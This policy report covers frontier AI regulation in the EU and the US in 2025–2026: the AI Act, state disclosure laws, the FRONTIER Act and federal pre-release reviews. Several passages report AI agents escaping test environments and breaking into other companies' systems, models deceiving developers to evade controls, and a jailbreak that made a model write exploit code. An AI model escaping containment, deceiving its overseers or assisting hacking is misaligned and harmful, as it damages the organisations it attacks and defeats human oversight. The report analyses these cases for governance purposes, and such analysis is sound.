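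Delaying a model can cost a frontier developer much more than employing compliance staff. A model that earns €10 million a day loses €300 million in sales if lawyers hold it back for a month, 60 times the annual cost in the illustration. Companies have already withheld or delayed AI products in the EU over laws other than the AI Act. In 2024 Meta withheld a model that could process images because of a dispute over privacy law, and Apple launched its AI features in the EU months after their American debut, a delay it blamed on a law on competition in digital markets. A company could respond to the AI Act's rules for large models in the same way. CSET thinks developers are unlikely to train separate models for different jurisdictions, because training costs too much, but they can save money by not offering a model in Europe.

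European companies have made similar complaints. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone important parts of the Act by two years. But Mistral signed the Code within weeks, so it evidently found the safety duties tolerable.

### What happened after the EU's privacy law

The AI Act's rules for large models are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on innovation. The best evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018 and that economists have studied in detail.

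Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in the Google Play store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the lost apps had few users, but nobody can tell in advance which new app will become popular. Allowing for this uncertainty, Janssen and colleagues estimated that the law would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third.

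In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018) compared venture investment in European and American technology companies before and after the law took effect. They found 17.6 percent fewer deals a week in the EU, relative to the United States, and a 39.6 percent fall in average deal size. Their data ended a few months after the law took effect, so some investors may only have been waiting to see how it worked.

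The law also helped large companies, at least for a while. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, examined more than 27,000 websites and their outside suppliers of advertising and other tools. A week after the law took effect, the websites used 15 percent fewer suppliers, and concentration among suppliers had risen by 17 percent, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, where regulators focused most. Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022) studied companies in 61 countries and found that exposure to the law cut profits by 8 percent on average. The percentage fall was almost twice as large for small technology companies, while large ones were barely affected.

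Together, these studies are strong evidence that regulating technology has economic costs, but they apply only partly to frontier AI. Privacy law applies to almost every business that holds customers' data, including millions of tiny ones, and it restricted something many of them needed to earn money. The AI Act's stricter duties were meant for a handful of developers with enormous budgets, and they mainly require testing, security and reports. A €5 million bill will not drive a third of these developers out of business. The studies also measure the privacy law's economic costs but leave out most of its benefits, just as a study of AI investment would not count an attack that testing had prevented.

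The finding that the GDPR increased market concentration is the one that best applies to the EU's AI rules. It requires only that compliance has a fixed cost and that cautious customers prefer a supplier with a large legal department. If the threshold stays at 10^25 floating-point operations while training gets cheaper, the rules will increasingly apply to the kind of company that suffered most under the GDPR. Even people who support the rules therefore have a strong reason to update the threshold.

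### Replies to the innovation objection

Supporters of the rules answer that most of the economic gain from AI comes from using it, and that most countries can benefit without building frontier models. A hospital in Lyon can save time with an American model, and a factory in Turin can adapt an open-weight one. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations over half a century. Nearly all the rest went to consumers, mainly through lower prices. If AI follows this pattern, Europe has more to lose from obstacles to using AI than from a few extra duties on its makers. But that argument fails if the makers respond by withholding their best models from Europe. People who fear dependence on the United States or China also want Europe to have its own developers, whatever the economics.

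Europe was also far behind before the rules applied. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. The legal scholar Anu Bradford argued in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that Europe lags mainly because of a market divided by language and national law, scarce capital for risky companies, harsh treatment of bankruptcy, and difficulty attracting foreign talent, rather than because of digital regulation. Investors may have anticipated the Act after the Commission proposed it in 2021, but that can hardly explain a gap that goes back decades.

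Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, is more positive about the Act. In Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), she says that it gives "innovators legal certainty" and leads towards AI that people and businesses can trust. One practical benefit is that a small company building a medical app on someone else's model now has a right to information about the model's abilities and limits, which would have been expensive to discover by itself. There is little evidence for the broader claim about trust. Antonija Vojnović, a compliance manager at the security company Span, told the same outlet that she did not expect the Act to change much and that awareness of how AI tools handle data might matter more.

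### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU has accepted part of the innovation objection. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. Its full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

It postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, credit and education, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It also simplified some paperwork for small and medium-sized companies. The duties for general-purpose models, the 10^25 threshold and the fines for breaking these rules stayed the same.

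The Omnibus therefore relaxed the rules on applications and kept those on frontier models, which is almost the reverse of what Andrew Ng recommends. The delay fits the argument that most of the gain comes from using AI, since the postponed duties would have fallen on thousands of ordinary businesses. But people whom an AI system wrongly rejects for a job or a loan will wait longer for protection. The amendments also undermined the promise of legal certainty because they took effect six days before the original deadline, and companies that had prepared early spent money sooner than they needed to.

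The Omnibus made the law stricter in some respects. It banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child abuse. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), the ban took effect on 2 December with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover. The Omnibus also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most products that a developer builds on its own model, which would normally include a chatbot like ChatGPT. For these products, the office can inspect premises, copy records and impose daily penalties on companies that refuse to cooperate.

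### Enforcement, and whether the Act is enough

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to the lawyer Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies.

By then the most urgent question was what the law could do about AI agents that escape a developer's control. That summer, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control* (Cakirtekin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen called loss of control one of the most serious security risks. In October, when Bengio, Hinton and hundreds of other scientists asked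 for an international body to oversee such tests, she said that the AI Act was already sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight*.

The rules as written give her argument some support. The Code requires developers to assess four dangers, including loss of control, and the European Commission has confirmed that the existing rules apply to AI agents. Developers must also report serious incidents, and Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had done so.

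But she weakened that case herself in November. She told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had no overall picture of the incidents and had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A reporting duty is of limited use when the company has not noticed the incident. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe.

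A second difficulty is that the Act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. On that reading, the Commission can punish a company after an escape but cannot require it to secure the test beforehand. The Code asks signatories to manage risks throughout development, but it is voluntary, and the companies could argue in court that the Act does not require this.

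The AI Office may also be too small. The experts who drafted the safety chapter wanted 100 people in its safety unit. Before the enforcement powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The experts recommended copying Britain's AI Security Institute, which had hired specialists from the leading companies by paying well and recruiting quickly. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) points out that Britain had not regulated the development of frontier models at all. The EU has so far done better at passing a law than at acquiring the expertise to enforce it.

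Stuart Russell and several European campaign groups wrote in an open letter, described by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. They also want the Commission to go beyond asking questions and, where necessary, to impose fines and remove models from the market.

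On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings would test whether the Act covers a model that escapes before its release. They would also anger President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

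## US state disclosure laws and the federal FRONTIER Act

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, American states turned to milder laws. California, New York and Illinois have each passed one that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. Bengio and Hinton had proposed in *Science* that developers be required to prove a model is safe, but none of the three laws requires this. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would add licensed assessors and a power to suspend dangerous work, but it would override much of the state legislation.

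### "Trust but verify"

The study that Newsom requested after the veto appeared in June 2025. Fei-Fei Li led it with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley. Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote it, called their approach "trust but verify", meaning that a government should use developers' expertise but also needs independent ways to check their claims.

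The study found that the industry had no agreed norms for transparency and disclosed little about how it acquires data, secures its models and tests them before release. It recommended protection for whistleblowers, legal protection for outsiders who test models, and a system for reporting harm after release.

SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, follows part of this advice. It protects safety staff who report catastrophic risks and gives companies and the public a way to report incidents. But it adopts much less of the advice on verification, because developers can decide whether to use outside testing and only have to describe how they use it.

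### What the three state laws require

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by its developer. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that such a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they recognise dangerous abilities, what safeguards they apply and how they protect model weights. Every three months, they must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally, which many other rules do not cover.

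| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025; final version March 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | In stages; audits start in January 2028 |
| Revenue test for the main duties | Above $500 million a year | Above $500 million a year | Above $500 million a year |
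| What developers publish | Safety framework; report on each new model | Safety framework; transparency reports | Safety framework; report on each new model; audit summary and redacted audit report |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

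New York's law was originally stricter. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that lawmakers amend it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the final version closely follows California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that lawmakers dropped outside audits and whistleblower protection and lowered the fines. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes partly to technology industry pressure. But New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office may be able to tighten some requirements without another legislative vote.

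*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state bills across the country had failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did had become law.

Illinois went furthest, becoming the first state to require annual outside audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The state Senate's version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer and bans fees that depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer can redact the report before giving it to the state. This is a serious weakness because the redacted parts may be the ones a regulator most needs.

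The definition of an incident is another weakness. In California, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it kills or injures someone. An AI agent could therefore break into another company's computers without meeting this part of the definition. A separate part covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer makes that judgement first, and it may have good reasons not to report the incident.

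### The first tests of SB 53

A watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 and rated its cybersecurity risk as "high". OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards at that level, against dangers such as a model sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put them in place.

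*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which the company believed this one could not. OpenAI called its own framework ambiguous on this point and admitted it had no definitive test for such independence. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

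The Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had published its rules and a report on the model. But nobody had the authority to settle the disagreement before customers received the model, and a company's promises do little to constrain it if it can call them ambiguous.

Turning published promises into legal duties also gives companies a reason to promise less. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the Midas Project's research, gives an example. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, thinner document for the new law instead of submitting its detailed safety policy. The document defined levels of risk but attached no binding safeguards to them.

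The fines do little to change this calculation, and bad publicity probably worries these companies more. SB 53 limits fines to $1 million per violation. An earlier version allowed up to $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. Gallagher puts Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion a year, so the maximum fine would have equalled less than half an hour of its sales.

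In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over an incident in which its models escaped from testing and broke into Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accused the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, both much broader grounds than SB 53. According to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta also said OpenAI had not answered detailed questions about other incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had found. The case suggests that general law may be more useful than a disclosure statute when a company is careless in a way lawmakers did not foresee.

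The public still has little evidence of how well SB 53 works. Incident reports are confidential, and the state's first anonymised summary is due in January 2027.

### Whether disclosure is enough

People who want strict rules say that disclosure doesn't prevent anything. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that under SB 53 a company basically has to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, adds that enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

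Some critics of SB 1047 consider the lighter approach proportionate. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argues that the technology is changing too fast for politicians to define the best safety practices. In Gallagher's account of this view, SB 53 is better because it does not prescribe them. A law that named particular tests in 2025 might have required companies to keep running those tests after models had learned to recognise them.

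Ball's argument is a good reason to leave the choice of tests open, but a much weaker reason to let a company decide how much danger other people should accept. Disclosure is a small burden for the large developers and can expose a broken promise, so it is easy to justify even to someone who doubts the risk of catastrophe. But SB 53 would do little to stop a developer that published a reckless plan and followed it.

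Gallagher suggests copying financial auditing. In the US, an independent board under a federal regulator writes the accounting rules that auditors hold companies to, rather than the companies themselves. For AI, the government would set the goal and license private bodies to work out how to measure it. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this idea.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

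| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year |
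| Very large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) for continuing assessment |

These tests keep small companies out, but a laboratory could spend $20 billion on a powerful model and still stay out of both upper tiers if it sold almost nothing. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so it could not respond if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computation.

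A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a company could not satisfy the law with a thin document. The bill also counts any loss of control as a reportable incident, even if no one is hurt.

An auditor checks whether the developer has followed its framework, while an IVO judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The bill's standard for "good enough" is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, which resembles Hinton's demand that companies show a model does more good than harm.

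Applying that standard requires probability estimates that nobody knows how to make reliably. Suppose a model is expected to bring benefits worth $40 billion but might cause a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. Two competent assessors could easily disagree about whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100. The expected loss is $10 billion at the lower estimate, so the model passes, and $100 billion at the higher one, so it fails.

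An IVO would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it planned to fix any problems, and the IVO would then say whether the plan was adequate, but it could not block a release. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access or failing to report, but does not expressly set a fine for rejecting its advice. The Commerce Department's regulations might add one.

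If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary could use this power against any frontier developer, with or without an IVO's warning.

The first order would be provisional and last up to 45 days. In an emergency the Secretary could issue it without notice. The developer could demand a hearing, where the government would have to justify the order. Courts could not normally review the order until the Secretary issued a final order. Final orders would last 90 days and could be renewed only on new findings. Violations would carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

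A company could therefore lose more than a month of work to an unjustified order before a judge reviewed it. An order might also come too late. The bill defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending", and METR's reviews suggest that current tests may not reveal such a risk in time. A slow, well-hidden failure would be harder to stop under this provision than a cyberattack in progress.

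### Assessors chosen and paid by the companies they assess

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who proposed punitive damages for near misses, argues that developers who pay their own assessors may get lenient grades. Standards can fall even without bribery, because an assessor that fails a client risks losing the next contract, and a developer can look for an assessor with less strict methods.

Good evidence for this mechanism comes from another field. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where companies normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the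 measurements. False reports of compliance became much rarer, and these factories polluted less.

The FRONTIER Act contains some of these protections. The Under Secretary could order a second assessment to check the first, and would have to revoke an IVO's licence if the models it had verified proved to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had already pointed out the problem. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, praises the bill for letting licensed organisations compete to improve their methods while the government can remove those whose work fails. The threat of losing a licence would work best where failures are frequent. A lenient assessor of catastrophic risk might keep its licence for years because no catastrophe had happened.

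The bill still lets developers choose and pay their assessors. Having the government assign assessors and collect the fees from developers would remove much of this conflict of interest at little extra cost. The bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone proves that wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Few organisations would accept the work without some protection, since one claim could bankrupt them, but this protection also covers ordinary carelessness.

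Finding enough assessors may be harder. Most of the people best able to judge frontier models work for the companies that build them, and the bill requires IVOs to be independent of the industry. If only two or three organisations qualified, the government would hesitate to revoke one's licence because its clients would have few alternatives. Accounting has a similar problem. After Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 over its audits of Enron, only four large firms remained to audit most of the biggest American companies.

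Under the FRONTIER Act, a shortage of IVOs would delay the duty to hire one. The duty would begin a year after the first IVO with room for clients received a licence, so it would never start if no organisation qualified. In Illinois, the industry group TechNet objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards or certification, the Daily Herald reported. State representative Daniel Didech answered that small specialist firms and the large accounting companies could already do the work, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. He is probably right about checking whether a company followed its own procedures, but very few people have the skill to judge whether those procedures would contain a deceptive model.

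### The fight over preemption

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Technology companies and the Trump administration want it because they fear 50 different sets of AI rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act shortly after the order, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes.

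In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws. According to Gallagher, it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification in return. The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing their own rules on developers about transparency, audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risks, but its federal duties would be stricter than most of the state rules they replaced. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as laws the Act is meant to preempt.

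States would keep their rules for protecting children and their general laws, including those on consumer protection, so lawsuits like California's against OpenAI could probably continue. State attorneys general could also receive the federal reports and sue developers for breaking the federal rules.

The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is weaker for these three laws than for AI law in general. The three share most of their definitions, and a developer could meet all three reporting deadlines by reporting everything within 72 hours. California and Illinois also let their agencies accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, so Congress could reduce duplication without cancelling any state law. The complaint would be much stronger if other states adopted conflicting requirements.

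A more practical problem is that the bill's ban on state rules would take effect immediately, while large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits. California might have to stop enforcing its framework requirement months before the federal one began. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence keeping the state laws in force until then.

States have asked for federal action while defending their own powers. According to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), Bonta joined attorneys general from both parties in urging Congress to regulate large AI models, and had opposed three federal attempts to block state rules. A federal floor would satisfy both wishes by setting minimum national duties and letting any state demand more, whereas the FRONTIER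 Act sets a ceiling on the subjects it covers. A proposal for such a floor entered the debate in November 2026. A floor would give companies less uniform rules, but it would protect the public better if a future Under Secretary set weak requirements.

The midterm elections that month made a federal floor, which states could exceed, more likely. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would have to reintroduce it. Democratic governors signed all three state laws the Act would cancel, which gives the new majority a reason to resist a ceiling. But Trump can veto whatever Congress passes, and three Democrats have already sponsored a bill that preempts the states. Any law that both sides accept will probably include some preemption, and Democrats now have more power to insist on strong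 federal duties in exchange.

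## The US government's control of model releases in 2026 and the argument over licensing

The FRONTIER Act would let a federal official suspend a dangerous model under rules set by Congress. In June 2026 the Trump administration took two models off the market without such rules, and then vetted the first customers of a third. Many critics described this as licensing. Some of the best-known people in AI had asked for a more orderly form of licensing three years earlier.

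### The licensing proposals of 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman proposed to a US Senate subcommittee an agency that would license AI above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. He did not want the rules to hold back smaller companies or open-source projects. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, opposed a new agency and preferred to regulate particular uses of AI. Bengio and Russell addressed the same subcommittee in July. Bengio compared regulating AI with the FDA's approval of medicines. Russell wanted the government to remove systems from the market if they copied themselves or broke into other computers.

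*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and 23 colleagues, set out the reasoning in more detail. It argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and spread quickly if a model is stolen or published, so punishing a company afterwards may be too late. Anderljung and his colleagues proposed safety standards, a duty to report to the government, and enforcement, with licensing as the strongest option. They acknowledged that licensing could protect large companies from competition. Several of them worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft.

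A licence for a frontier model would involve four stages:

1. Application: the developer checks whether its model meets the legal trigger, such as a compute threshold or a dangerous ability. If it does, the developer sends the agency a safety case, its test results and its plans for release.
2. Testing: agency staff run their own tests, try to get round the safeguards and compare the results with the developer's claims.
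3. Decision: by a fixed date, the agency approves the release, approves it with conditions or refuses it, and gives written reasons. It can revoke the licence later if new evidence appears or the developer changes the model substantially.
4. Appeal: the developer can ask a higher authority to reconsider and can then go to court. An American judge would not normally repeat the tests, but would check that the agency had stayed within the law, considered the evidence and explained its decision.

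### Executive Order 14409 and the June export controls

Trump returned to office promising to remove rules on AI, but his administration became more cautious after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House drafted an executive order that would have let officials examine such models for 90 days before release. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand. Frazier and Rozenshtein report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026) that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had telephoned the president that morning and passed on fears that a voluntary review would turn into licensing and give China the lead.

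On 2 June Trump signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use secret tests of hacking ability to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom they would choose with officials. The section on these reviews ends with a statement that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

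Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. He understood the order to apply only to models with a large jump in hacking ability. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days end with a release to trusted partners, not necessarily to the public. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long these partners can have exclusive access to a model.

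On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners for defensive security work, and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went to the public. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using either version. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the government's records. The company could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

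Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards. They had got Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models, including one from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. If this is right, the jailbreak added almost no risk.

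The government has not published its own assessment, and the jailbreak may not have been its only worry. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an Axios report in which an official said the administration had already tried and failed to make Anthropic pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. That would be a reasonable aim, since a few weeks' notice of a powerful hacking tool helps defenders, but it has little to do with whether Fable 5's safeguards were good enough.

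The department and Anthropic negotiated in private for the next 18 days, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office. Approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter. The filter blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had also agreed to report malicious activity and to work with the government on the release of future models, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

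### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

OpenAI had planned to launch its next model, GPT-5.6, publicly on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead gave the model only to a small group of partners, and officials approved access customer by customer, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and from people defending computer networks. Altman wrote on X that he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, a day after the administration reportedly gave its approval. Forlini (2026) reports in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Google also gave the government early access to a model that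 month.

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline of 1 August but refused to publish it. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them," one official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). People who attended briefings told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models. During the 30-day review, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Officials from various agencies would take part, with no single office in charge.

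In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked for the text of the White House's AI framework, Semafor reported. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), argued that Congress needs to see the framework while it writes its own rules. Protect Democracy had also sued under the Freedom of Information Act. The administration refused to hand over the key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

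Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of the records it withheld. One is the framework itself, which is seven pages long. Another 28, mostly emails to AI companies, name partners that officials had cleared for early access. The latest is dated 17 September, so the vetting of customers continued long after GPT-5.6 went on sale. The only record about the legal basis for the framework and the vetting is a draft of the executive order from May. The government says that disclosure could gravely damage national security, although the order made only the tests and the threshold secret.

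### Whether this amounts to licensing

The administration bases its denial on the text of the order. No statute or regulation requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model in the United States. Officials still call the framework voluntary, and the White House used the same word for another accord in September.

Analysts with very different politics do not believe them. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the administration decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and that these powers together amount to licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, describes the order as "de facto involuntary licensing". Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that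 the result would be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything the Biden administration had done.

The events of June mostly support them. Anthropic released a model against officials' wishes and within three days could no longer offer it. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to a request that it plainly disliked. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Lutnick then announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The June controls were also legally a licensing requirement, though for exports. Lutnick's letter ended them by stating that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export the two models.

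The Center for American Progress sees a stark contradiction between the controls and the order signed ten days earlier. But the order's disclaimer covers only the section on voluntary reviews, and another section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore use export law to stop a model without breaching the order, so the disclaimer restricted the government much less than it seemed to.

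"Licensing in practice" fairly describes how the government treated two companies in June, but it is less clear that it describes the whole system. Weaker models and open models seem to be outside that system, and the framework may be milder than the events that preceded it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned in July that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. Developers can formally decline, but what happened to Fable 5 may discourage them from doing so.

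### Capture by the leading companies

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to win control of the agencies that regulate them, because each decision matters far more to the companies than to any one member of the public. An AI regulator would also depend on the leading developers for expertise, and many of its staff might hope to work for them later.

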